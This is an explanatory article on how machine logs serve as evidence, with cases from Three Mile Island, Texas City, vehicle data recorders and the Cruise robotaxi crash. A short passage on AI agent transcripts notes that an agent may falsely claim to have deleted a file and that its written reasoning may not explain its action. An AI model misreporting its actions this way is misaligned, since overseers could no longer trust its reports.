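# Machine logs as evidence of physical events and of what AI systems did

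## What a log is and what it takes to believe one

A log is a record that software writes automatically about events in a system, usually with one entry per event. Web servers, cars, chemical plants and AI models that carry out tasks on a computer all produce logs. Engineers first used them mostly to find faults. Investigators and courts now use them for the harder job of establishing what happened in the physical world, or what a machine did, when perhaps nobody was watching. A log alone can support some of those conclusions, but others need evidence from outside the machine. Telling which conclusions need it requires careful attention to how log entries are made.

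An entry is a single item in a log, normally giving a time, a source and a statement of what happened. *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes one from a Windows computer. It gives the date 3/6/2006, the time 2:56:40 PM, the computer's name, the event number 517 and the sentence "The audit log was cleared". It also lists two accounts, SYSTEM as the primary user and userk as the client. It does not identify a person, because the entry would look the same whoever was using userk's account.

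*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), NIST's draft replacement for the manual, defines an event as "an observable occurrence in a computing asset". Read strictly, this definition covers a change of voltage at the input of a refinery controller but not the opening of the valve. Most of the trouble with using logs as evidence about the world comes from having to infer physical events from such signals.

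### The main kinds of record

Operating systems keep two kinds of records that matter to investigators. System events cover the machine's own operation, such as a shutdown or the start of a service, while audit records cover security events such as logins, file accesses and account changes. Administrators choose much of what the logs include. According to Kent and Souppaya, systems typically log failures and only the most significant successes, so a log is incomplete from the start.

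In process plants, the corresponding record is the historian, a database of measurements, events and alarms from the equipment. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes local historians that collect data and a plant-level historian that gathers it from them. Two databases in one plant may therefore hold the same reading because one copied it from the other.

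Vehicles carry an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. US rules long required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, raised that to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Manufacturers won a delay, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in the requirement over four years, starting on September 1, 2028.

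The newest kind is the transcript, the record of one AI agent's run. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by acting through software tools. Each such action, together with its result, is a tool call. A transcript holds the agent's instructions, its tool calls and, where the developer keeps it, its chain of thought, the text the model writes to work through a problem before it acts or answers. If the model writes that it has deleted a file, that statement may be false, while the file system's reply is much closer to an ordinary log entry. Standards for such records are still young. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) went to a vote as a draft between November 2025 and February 2026.

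### Five links between an entry and an event

A log entry is a statement that software writes when a condition in its code is met. For example, a programmer decided, perhaps years earlier, that the program should write "valve open" when a certain input changes from 0 to 1. The entry is not a direct observation of the valve, so an investigator relies on five links to get from those words to an open valve.

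1. Measurement. A sensor turned the valve's position into a signal. A stuck switch sends the same signal wherever the valve is.
2. Writing. Software turned the signal into an entry. It may write "open" when it issues the command to open, before anything has moved, or someone may have fabricated the entry.
3. Timing. A clock gave the entry its time. The clock may be wrong, or the time may belong to a different moment, as in web server logs that record when the server finished handling a request.
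4. Storage. The entry survived unchanged until someone collected it. Entries can vanish, and an intruder with enough access can rewrite them.
5. Reading. An examiner understood the entry correctly. Software that displays a log can drop a field or misinterpret it, and so can a person.

If each of the five links held 99 times in 100, and their failures were independent, all five would hold about 95 times in 100.

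A failure in the first link can leave the other four intact. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers after a distillation tower overfilled. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that the liquid reached 30 metres while the level transmitter indicated 2.64 metres and falling. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports the lead federal investigator's finding that the indicator wrongly showed the level falling back toward normal from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m. A data historian could have stored every reading with the correct time and kept it safe from alteration, and the recorded level would still have been wrong by about 27 metres.

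Sound data can still be misread. Casey (2025), in the teaching slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, quotes a forensic report's conclusion that an iPhone's location history put the defendant's phone "at the scene of the murder at the time of the murder". The stored location was centred two doors away, with an uncertainty of 43 metres. That circle included the scene, but also ground on every side of it. The phone's stored arrival and departure times are also roughly three minutes to an hour later than the real ones.

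### How much one entry should change a belief

Forensic scientists' standard measure of the weight of a piece of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true (Gruber, 2025, *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence*).

Take a valve that opens during some start-ups of a plant and stays shut during others. Suppose tests have shown that the entry "valve open" appears in 98% of the start-ups in which the valve opens, and in 2% of those in which it does not. Then

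likelihood ratio = P(entry | valve opened) / P(entry | valve stayed shut) = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49.

The ratio multiplies the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looked at the log. If the valve opens in one start-up out of ten, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the entry raises them to 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. Counting gives the same result. In 1,000 start-ups, the valve opens 100 times, producing 98 entries, and stays shut 900 times, producing 18 false entries. So 98 of the 116 entries, or about 84%, are true.

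The probability an investigator wants, that the valve was open given the entry, is 84%. The 98% is the probability of the entry given an open valve, and people have long confused the two. The first probability also depends on how often the valve opens. If it opens in one start-up out of a thousand, the same entry from the same equipment leaves the probability that it was open below 5%.

Real cases seldom come with such numbers. To get them, somebody would have to run the equipment many times, both with the valve opening and with it staying shut, and count how often the entry appeared. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended the likelihood ratio for forensic reports in general (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016, *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*). Gruber finds that digital forensic examiners use it only in niche fields and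 rarely give any structured estimate of uncertainty. Even without figures, the ratio is useful because it makes the examiner ask how often the entry would appear if the claim were false.

### Why a second log may add nothing

Suppose the plant has two logs, one in the valve's controller and one in the historian, and both contain the entry. We can multiply their likelihood ratios, 49 by 49, only if the two logs err independently. If they do, the odds are 2,401 to 9, a probability of 99.6%.

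The multiplication is correct only if the two logs err independently. If both record the same position switch, and that switch causes all the errors, then both contain the false entry whenever it sticks. The two entries appear together in 98% of the start-ups with an open valve and in 2% of the others, the same rates as for either entry alone, so the ratio stays at 49 and the probability at 84%.

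Partial sharing weakens the combined evidence nearly as much. If half of the false entries come from the switch and the other half from separate faults in each logging program, both logs are false together in just over 1% of the start-ups in which the valve stays shut, and the combined ratio is about 96 instead of 2,401. Adding more logs on the same switch would hardly help. The switch alone makes all of them false in 1% of those start-ups, so the ratio can never exceed 100, however many logs the plant keeps.

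Two records are independent if their errors do not share a cause. For the valve, a flow meter further down the pipe with its own wiring and logger would come close to providing an independent record. The number of files, or of companies holding them, does not affect whether the records are independent.

Whether one log is an independent check on another also depends on which error is in question. *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) describes a harassment case in which a Unix computer's login log suggested that the main suspect was logged in at the time of one act. The system had failed to record his logout, so he appeared to have stayed connected for 5 days, 16 hours and 44 minutes. Another log on the system, which records the programs each account runs, showed nothing running under his account at the time. Only one of the other sessions was active, and it implicated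 somebody else. The second log was a real check on who was active, because a missed logout could not corrupt it. It was a poor check on when the activity happened, because both logs were on the same system, whose clock was four minutes fast.

### Grading evidence in words

In that 2002 paper, Eoghan Casey, a digital forensics researcher, proposed a seven-level scale for examiners who cannot calculate a ratio. He modeled it on storm scales such as the Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes by the damage they leave. His 2025 slides contain a revised version.

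| Level | Wording (2002) | Indicators (2002) | Indicators (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Erroneous or incorrect | Contradicts known facts | Contradicts known facts; extreme conflict with the hypothesis |
| C1 | Highly uncertain | Highly questionable, for instance with signs of tampering | Highly questionable; very strong conflict with the hypothesis |
| C2 | Somewhat uncertain | One source, without protection against tampering | One source that is not difficult to tamper with |
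| C3 | Possible | Harder to tamper with, but too little evidence or unexplained inconsistencies | The same, judged against the hypothesis |
| C4 | Probable | Protected evidence, or agreement of independent unprotected sources | Much harder to tamper with; independent sources; strong fit with the hypothesis |
| C5 | Almost certain | Agreement of independent protected sources, with small uncertainties | Very much harder to tamper with; independent sources; very strong fit, with small uncertainties |
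| C6 | Certain | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Tamper-proof or tamper-evident; extremely strong fit |

Casey applies the scale to a murder case from 1995. The suspect's alibi depended largely on when someone had last configured a network device at his workplace. The device had no clock of its own and took the time from a computer that the suspect controlled. Investigators had not collected that computer, so nobody could establish whether he had faked the time. Casey rates the record C2 because there was no sign of tampering, but tampering would have been easy.

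In the 2002 version, the levels applied to data and expressly not to conclusions, since people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data. In the 2025 version, the examiner grades the evidence in light of each competing hypothesis, which brings the scale closer to the likelihood ratio. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, by AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, goes further and combines the scale with Bayesian reasoning, the updating of odds used in the valve example.

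The scale is weakest at the first link because its grades mostly concern tampering and agreement between sources. Under the 2002 rules, an entry with a cryptographic signature earns C4, "probable", even if the signal came from a stuck switch. An examiner using the 2025 version can catch this, but only by listing a stuck switch among the hypotheses. Courts may still prefer verbal grades. According to Casey's slides, lay decision-makers understand them better than numbers, though numbers are more precise. In a comment for Communications of the ACM, Casey describes a UK standard that pairs verbal grades with orders of magnitude for the ratio.

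### What happened, what caused it, and why

A log entry can be good evidence on one question and nearly useless on another. Casey prints a web server entry, dated March 8, 2002, for a request that told the server to fetch a file called su.exe from another computer. If nobody altered the log, the entry is fairly good evidence that the request arrived. It leaves open whether the server carried out the command, because the server returned a code that indicates overload and is compatible with either outcome.

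It is harder to establish what caused the request. The entry gives a network address, but an attacker can work through somebody else's computer. In another intrusion, officers served a warrant at a suspected hacker's home in California and found a compromised computer and its innocent owner. Several independent logs that agreed on the address would not have prevented the mistake, since each would have correctly recorded the address of the compromised computer. In the 2025 slides, Casey says that forensic computing does not determine the cause of events and can only indicate how well the evidence fits the different causes an examiner considers.

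The server acted as it did because the request exploited a flaw that let outsiders run commands. An engineer can find such a flaw by studying the software, whatever the log contains. This method mostly doesn't work for an AI agent, because its behaviour comes from training and no programmer wrote a line of code that explains why it ran a particular command. The transcript may include a chain of thought that gives a reason, but the transcript alone is not enough to determine whether that reason had anything to do with the action.

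## How a physical event becomes a log entry

A signal passes through four stages before it becomes a log entry. A sensor samples a physical quantity, software filters the samples and may sort them into categories, a rule determines whether the result counts as an event, and a writing routine puts it into a fixed format. Every stage discards information, and some add information that was not in the signal. The event data recorder in a car is a good example because its stages are simple and engineers have tested its stored values against better instruments.

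### From the wheel to the stored number

Sampling misses what happens between readings. At the two readings a second that US rules long required, a car travelling at 64 km/h covers almost 9 metres from one reading to the next. If it is braking hard, at 0.8 g, it slows by about 14 km/h in that time. Some manufacturers recorded more often but for a shorter period. For *Accuracy of Pre-Crash Speed Recorded in 2009 Mitsubishi Lancer Event Data Recorders* (2013), Vandiver, Ikram and Randles ran a Lancer on rollers, triggered artificial airbag events and found that it stored ten readings a second for only 2.3 seconds. If a driver began to brake three seconds before a crash, the recording would miss the start of the braking.

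In a violent crash, the acceleration can also exceed the range a sensor can measure. Engineers call this clipping, and it makes the recorder understate how much speed the car lost. According to *Accuracy of 2016-2022 EDRs in IIHS crash tests* (King, Rich and colleagues, 2024), since September 2014 US rules have required manufacturers to report whether clipping occurred and when it began.

Filtering and rounding change the numbers further. King and colleagues describe earlier tests of Hondas whose recorders took their speed from the speedometer. The speedometer smoothed the raw wheel signal, so the recorded speed lagged behind the car's actual speed during hard braking. One generation of Toyota recorders rounded every speed down to an even number, so 63.9 km/h was recorded as 62 km/h.

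A car's recorder saves nothing permanently until the car suffers a large enough jolt. To check Toyota recorders on a test track, NHTSA engineers had to drive the cars into the rear of a moving target vehicle, hard enough to trigger a recording but not to fire an airbag. They obtained 28 recordings this way. A gentler contact might have left no recording, so an empty memory does not prove that the car touched nothing.

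The routine that writes the log entry also labels the value. In the US rule, the label "Speed, Vehicle Indicated" means the speed shown on the speedometer. King and colleagues point out that the recorded value must be within 1 km/h of the speedometer's, but that no US regulation specifies how accurate a passenger car's speedometer must be. The rule therefore does not guarantee that the entry matches the car's speed over the ground.

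### Commands, measurements and inferences

Labels are most misleading when they hide what kind of thing an entry records. An entry may record a command that a controller sent, a state that a sensor measured, or a state that software inferred from other readings. For example, "valve closed" could mean that the control program sent the signal to close, that a switch detected the valve in its closed position, or that software inferred the valve was closed because the flow downstream had stopped.

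The difference matters because each kind of entry can be wrong for different reasons. A recorded command is strong evidence that the controller issued it, but it is evidence that the valve moved only to the extent that the valve usually responds to commands. A measurement is only as reliable as the sensor. An inference depends on every sensor that feeds it and on the reasoning that connects their readings, which may rely on an assumption that is false that day.

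The best-known case of a command mistaken for a measurement is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought the light meant that the valve was shut.

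They also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank on which the valve sat, and thought the system held too much water. So they cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the reactor core, which suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection running.

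The plant had installed the light after an incident a year earlier in which the same kind of valve stuck open. But the light could not help operators detect a stuck valve. Once the controller has sent the signal, the light looks the same whether the valve closes or sticks, so the likelihood ratio between "closed" and "stuck open" is exactly 1. The light could only show whether the controller had sent the signal, which the operators did not need to know.

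The temperature of the drain pipe below the valve was a real measurement. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, who remembered readings of around 230°F, reasoned that a small leak usually kept the pipe close to 200°F and that the pipe would need time to cool because the valve had just released hot steam. This explanation was reasonable in the first minutes, when the pipe would have been hot whether or not the valve had closed, but it became less reasonable the longer the pipe stayed hot. How strongly a high reading indicated that the valve was still open therefore depended on how long ago it had opened, which a single reading does not show.

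The accident was also recorded less well than the plant's instruments allowed. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The printer that registered them fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, losing some of the information, and several instruments went off their scales. The regulator did not require a data recorder, but fortunately for investigators, the reactor's manufacturer had installed a temporary one for the plant's start-up and never removed it.

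### How accurate vehicle recorders are

The speed in an event data recorder is a measured state, and it is accurate under steady conditions. *Validation of Event Data Recorders in High Severity Full‑Frontal Crash Tests* (2013) covers 41 recorders from model year 2012 cars by seven manufacturers. The cars hit a barrier head-on at about 56 km/h, and the recorded speed differed from the laboratory's measurement by 0.58 km/h on average, or 1.0%.

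King and colleagues studied recorders from newer cars, covering 15 brands and model years 2016 to 2022. Because NHTSA had stopped reading the recorders in its own crash tests after 2012, they bought used modules from the salvage yard that takes wrecks from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-testing body. In 42 tests at about 64 km/h, the last recorded speed was on average 0.2 km/h below the speed the laboratory measured, with errors from 2.2 km/h too low to 1.9 km/h too high. Some of the error comes from storing speed as a whole number. This matters little at 64 km/h, but a recorder that cuts 4.99 km/h down to 4 is 20% low.

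These tests are less reassuring than they look, because the cars in them ran into the barrier at a steady speed, and drivers who see a crash coming usually brake. Recorders generally work out speed from the rotation of the wheels or the transmission, and a braked wheel turns more slowly than the car's motion would require. If *v* is the car's true speed and *s* the slip, the fraction by which the wheel falls short, then

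recorded speed = *v* × (1 − *s*).

When a car is travelling at 100 km/h with 10% wheel slip, the recorder stores 90 km/h. A locked wheel has 100% slip, so the recorder can store zero while the car is still sliding. Anti-lock brakes prevent full lock-up by releasing and reapplying the brakes, which makes the error come and go. *The Accuracy of Speed Captured by Commercial Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2004) describes such a pattern in trucks and buses, whose recorded speed closely matched the speed measured by a calibrated optical instrument during acceleration but repeatedly fell below it during hard braking.

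Delay has the opposite effect, because a speed value that is a few tenths of a second old is too high if the car has been braking since. In tests of 2010 and 2011 Toyota Camrys, recorded speeds during steady driving were between 2.3 km/h below and 0.4 km/h above the speed measured by satellite positioning. Under heavy braking, they were between 7 km/h below and 15 km/h above it.

Sideways sliding also causes errors, because a freely rolling wheel registers only the part of the car's motion along the wheel's own direction. A car skidding at 60 degrees to its heading would record about half its true speed. *A Compendium of Passenger Vehicle Event Data Recorder Literature*, a review of validation studies, concludes that recorders measure wheel speed accurately but still tend to report less than the car's true speed, mainly because of slip and sideways sliding. When a wheel spins on ice, the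 recorder reports more than the true speed. The speed recorded before a driver brakes is therefore considerably more reliable than the speeds recorded during the skid.

The reference instrument can be wrong too. King and colleagues compared measurements of the change in speed during the crash, as well as speed before impact. In four tests in which only a quarter of the car's front struck the barrier, the recorder and the laboratory's accelerometer disagreed badly. The researchers then tracked marks on the cars' roofs in overhead video shot at 500 frames a second, and the video agreed more closely with the recorder. Without the video, they might have assumed the recorder was wrong because it was the cheaper instrument.

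### What the Cruise robotaxi recorded

Inferred states cause the hardest problems, as a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 illustrates. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing an intersection next to a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of the Cruise car, which hit her, ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

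Much of the public evidence comes from a filing in which Cruise (2024) released two reviews it had commissioned, a legal one by Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi's software classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The collision detector uses the positions of nearby objects just before an impact to work out where the car was hit. At that moment the pedestrian was mostly hidden from the lidar, the laser scanners that the software used to track objects. The scanners detected only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, and the tracking data placed her beside the car.

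The software treated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so it ordered the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane. Because its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, the software rejected the spot as a stopping point and the car moved off.

Exponent's timeline contains all three kinds of record within about six seconds:

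| Seconds from impact | In the vehicle's data | Kind of record | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Pedestrian, last correct classification | Inferred | She was on the road in front of the car |
| −0.25 | Steer and brake | Command | Car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her |
| 0 | Side impact | Inferred | Front bumper hit her |
| 1.78 | Speed zero | Measured | Car stopped on top of her |
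| 1.83 | Pull over | Command | Car started to drag her |
| 3.8 | Wheelspin | Measured | Her body resisted the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Reduced ability to drive | Inferred from wheel speeds | Car began its final stop, with her still underneath |

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed to the crash. The system that produced the false entry was working as designed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) acknowledges that the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and that an update would have kept the car stationary.

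The car's sensor data were better evidence of what happened than the software's inference. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, although the car never exceeded 7.7 mph during the pull-over. The mismatch in wheel speeds eventually made the software stop the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software interpreted the mismatch as a problem with the car's ability to drive and never connected it with a person. Yet one camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

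The measured stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. A recorder taking two readings a second would have had a one-in-ten chance of catching it, and one taking ten readings a second would have had an even chance. That night, before they knew about the dragging, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The speed data do contain such a stop, but the statement gave a false account of what happened because it left out the dragging.

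### What Cruise knew and what regulators heard

Cruise received the data in stages. Within minutes the car transmitted a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but employees received no notice of it until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from data at the company's remote assistance center that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Even earlier, a contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and had photographed the trail.

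More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on October 3. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company intended to play the full video and let officials ask questions, and it did not bring up the dragging with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or the mayor's office. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video fully and clearly. City transport, police and fire officials did see it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Fortune (2024) reports that early on, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

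NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours. Koopman's timeline shows, however, that Cruise's written reports to the agency after one day and after ten days left out the dragging, and only the November 2 report included it. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so its account of the meetings rests mainly on the memories of Cruise employees and on documents from the time. It also examined machine records, but they left two questions unresolved. A forensic review could not establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown the DMV. The logs of Cruise's incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene.

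### Why a learned classifier makes this harder

The entry "side impact" accurately recorded the software's result, but that result was false, like the level readings at Texas City. An engineer can take out a level transmitter and test it, but a learned classifier, a program that derives its categories from training examples, has no single written condition to inspect. To find out how often it is wrong, somebody has to run it on many cases and count the errors.

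How software classifies an object also depends on the conditions. Cruise's software first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her and tracked her consistently while she walked and stood. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, as she was carried on its hood, the software's classification of her became intermittent.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on an entry's weight as evidence. Suppose a detector reports "side impact" in 95% of side impacts and 2% of ordinary frontal ones, a likelihood ratio of 47.5. In one frontal impact out of a hundred, the car hits something low that the lidar cannot detect, and the detector then reports "side impact" 60% of the time. Over all frontal impacts, the rate of false reports is still only about 2.6%, so a test on a representative mix of crashes would give a ratio of about 37. For a person lying on the road, the correct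 ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so the entry is almost no evidence of a side impact, even though it looks the same as in any other case.

Rare conditions also take a lot of work to test. Quinn Emanuel describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in over five million miles, so Cruise could not estimate the error rate from injuries alone. It spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations. In its recall report, Cruise estimated the risk of another such collision with serious injury at one in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

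A single mistake may cause errors in several log entries. The Cruise car used the same wrong position for the pedestrian to locate the impact, estimate its severity and decide to pull over, much as the two valve logs depended on one switch.

Finding out which inference failed also takes work. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says the software lost track of the pedestrian and in essence forgot her. Exponent agrees that the tracking failed, but says that losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. The harm came from the software's wrong estimate of her position. Exponent's published report blacks out most of its description of the perception software, so it is not publicly known how much of the tracking was learned. The report does disclose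 that a deep learning model predicted how people and vehicles would move.

### Keeping the raw data

A company can keep the raw sensor data and examine them again. In the Cruise case, Exponent's engineers went through the recordings frame by frame and found that the legs had been visible all along. A summary log could not have shown this, because the software had never classified or tracked the legs.

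Raw data take up far more space than log entries. Twenty seconds of speed at ten readings a second is 200 numbers, which fit into a few hundred bytes. Nine cameras, the number in Cruise's full video, produce about 6 terabytes an hour if each delivers 30 uncompressed high-definition color images a second. Compressing the video to 10 megabits a second per camera would reduce that to about 40 gigabytes but lose some detail. The recall covered 950 driving systems. If each ran for ten hours a day, together they would generate almost 400 terabytes of compressed video daily, not counting lidar data.

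Moving the data takes time as well. Cruise could start the main transfer only after police let it take the car back to its premises, at about 1:30 a.m., and the full upload took about five hours. Keeping the data for a long time also creates privacy problems, because it includes images of injured people and passers-by.

Raw data are still limited to what the sensors captured and the company kept. Later analysis cannot recover the part of the pedestrian's body that the lidar did not detect. The full video had no sound, although one remote operator recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps" as the crash happened.

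The usual compromise is to keep raw data only around events that the software flags. Cruise's car prioritized its collision video because the software had detected a collision, even though it got the location wrong. If the software had missed the collision, nothing would have marked that video as important. Recordings of events the software misses are therefore the most likely to be lost. A company can reduce this problem by also keeping a random sample of the driving in which the software flagged nothing and having people check it for missed events.

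## How entries from different machines are put in order

All seven entries in the timeline of the Cruise crash came from one car. Most large failures leave entries on many machines, often owned by different companies, and an investigator has to merge them to work out what caused what. A cause must come before its effect, so putting entries in the wrong order can make an effect look like the cause. For example, a generator might disconnect from a power grid within a second of a sharp rise in voltage. If the voltage rose first, the generator's protection equipment probably reacted to it, but if the generator disconnected first, its loss may have helped push the voltage up. The entries could be identical in both cases except for their times.

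The order of events can only rule out explanations. A voltage rise after the disconnection cannot have caused it, but an earlier rise may be unrelated.

### Why clocks disagree

A clock's offset is the difference between its reading and the true time, and its drift is the rate at which the offset changes. If the drift is steady, then

reading = true time + starting offset + drift × time elapsed.

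Most computers keep time with a quartz crystal. A crystal that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains 1.7 seconds a day, so a recorder set correctly on January 1 would be almost a minute ahead by the end of the month. That error is far too large for determining whether a driver-assistance system was on in the last seconds before a crash.

Computers on a network usually correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol. The computer sends a request to a time server at *t*₁ and receives the reply at *t*₄, both by its own clock. The server receives the request at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, both by the server's clock. The computer then estimates how far it is behind the server:

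correction = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2.

The formula assumes that the request and the reply took equally long to travel. If they did not, the estimate is wrong by at most half of the total travel time, or 30 milliseconds for a round trip of 60. Typical errors are a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds over the internet and often less than one millisecond on a local network. A GPS receiver can keep a clock accurate to about a millionth of a second. These figures hold only while the synchronization works. The number of decimal places in a time stamp doesn't show whether it does, because a machine that lost contact with its time server months ago still writes just as many.

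Time zones cause larger but more obvious errors. When it is 12:33 p.m. in Madrid in April, it is 11:33 a.m. in Lisbon and 10:33 a.m. in UTC, the international reference time. Many logs do not include the time zone. An error of exactly one hour is easy to spot among events that were seconds apart. Entries from the autumn night when the clocks go back are harder to place, because 2:30 a.m. may occur twice.

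### When an event happened and when a machine wrote it down

Even with perfect clocks, entries can be put in the wrong order, because a time stamp may give the time the entry was written rather than the time of the event. In an extreme case, the alarm printer at Three Mile Island fell more than an hour behind.

A delay of a few seconds in recording events can reverse their order in a log. Suppose a control center polls each substation for its status every four seconds and timestamps the replies as they arrive. Breaker A opens at 12:00:01 and breaker B, at another substation, opens at 12:00:02. If the center next polls B's substation at 12:00:02.5 and A's at 12:00:04, its log will show B opening 1.5 seconds before A, even though both timestamps came from the same accurate clock.

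### When two times are too close to call

Suppose one log records a pump failure at 12:00:00.4 and another records a pressure alarm at 12:00:00.9, and each time is accurate to within 0.3 seconds. The pump then failed between 12:00:00.1 and 12:00:00.7, and the alarm went off between 12:00:00.6 and 12:00:01.2. These intervals overlap, so the alarm could have come first. The logs would establish the order only if the gap between the two times, here 0.5 seconds, were larger than the two errors added together, here 0.6 seconds.

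The pump may still be more likely to have come first. If each clock's error is equally likely to be anything up to 0.3 seconds either way, and never more, and the two clocks err independently, the chance that the alarm came first is about 1.4%. But people also use "accurate to 0.3 seconds" to mean that the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error, is 0.3 seconds. If the errors are still independent but follow a bell curve, the chance is about 12%.

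If the pump and the alarm take their times from the same clock, its offset shifts both entries equally, so the time between them is still correct. A shared source therefore helps here, whereas the switch shared by the two valve logs made the second log worthless as a check. The clock in Casey's harassment case was four minutes fast, which was a problem for matching the logs with events elsewhere but not for ordering entries within that system.

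### Ordering events without clocks

An investigator can put some events in order without using time stamps at all. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out how in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He treated each process, such as a program running on one machine, as a sequence of events. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if any of these conditions holds:

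1. *a* and *b* are in the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. For some other event *c*, *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*. This property is called transitivity.

For example, a control center orders a substation to open a breaker. The substation opens it and sends a confirmation. After receiving the confirmation, the center orders a power plant to reduce its output. The breaker therefore opened before the plant received its order, even if the plant's clock is ten minutes slow and its entry has the earlier time stamp.

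Suppose the plant also logged a voltage alarm just before the order arrived. No chain of messages links the alarm to the opening of the breaker in either direction, so the relation does not order them. Lamport called such events concurrent, but they need not have happened at the same moment. The alarm may have come well before the breaker opened or shortly afterward.

The first condition concerns the order of events in a process. This can differ from the order of lines in a log file, because a program that does several things at once may write its entries out of sequence.

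An event on one machine can also affect an event on another without any message between them. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a second computer. The first request came earlier and may have prompted the second, but neither computer has any record of the call. This problem occurs throughout power grids, because one generator's disconnection can change the voltage at another through the power lines without either plant sending the other a message. Investigators therefore need clocks to put events on a grid in order. The happened-before relation is more useful for software, where it can, for instance, place an AI agent's action between two other events when the action's time stamp is missing.

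### Correcting clocks after the fact

Investigators can often work out how wrong a clock was by finding events that appear in two logs. The best events for this are physical ones that both machines measured directly, such as a short circuit that makes the voltage dip across a whole region almost at once. If the dip is timed 2.0 seconds later in a plant's log than in the log of a recorder with GPS time, the plant's clock was 2.0 seconds fast. A second shared event shows how quickly the clock drifted. If the plant's clock was 3.4 seconds fast ten hours later, it gained 0.14 seconds an hour, and an entry from halfway between the two events needs a correction of 2.7 seconds.

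Messages between machines can also show how far apart their clocks are, but each message gives only a limit, because it takes an unknown time to arrive. Suppose machine A logs sending a message at 12:00:00.0 and machine B logs receiving it at 11:59:58.0. B's clock must be at least 2.0 seconds behind A's. If B then logs sending a reply at 11:59:58.3 and A logs receiving it at 12:00:00.5, B's clock is at most 2.2 seconds behind. The Network Time Protocol makes the same calculation using new messages instead of old log entries.

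The correction will be wrong if somebody reset the clock between the shared events, though a third shared event may reveal the reset. It will also be wrong if the investigator pairs entries that belong to different events, an easy mistake when hundreds of breakers open within minutes. An investigator who aligns two logs by assuming that a voltage rise disconnected a generator would be reasoning in a circle if they then used the aligned times as evidence that the voltage rose first.

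### The North American blackout of August 2003

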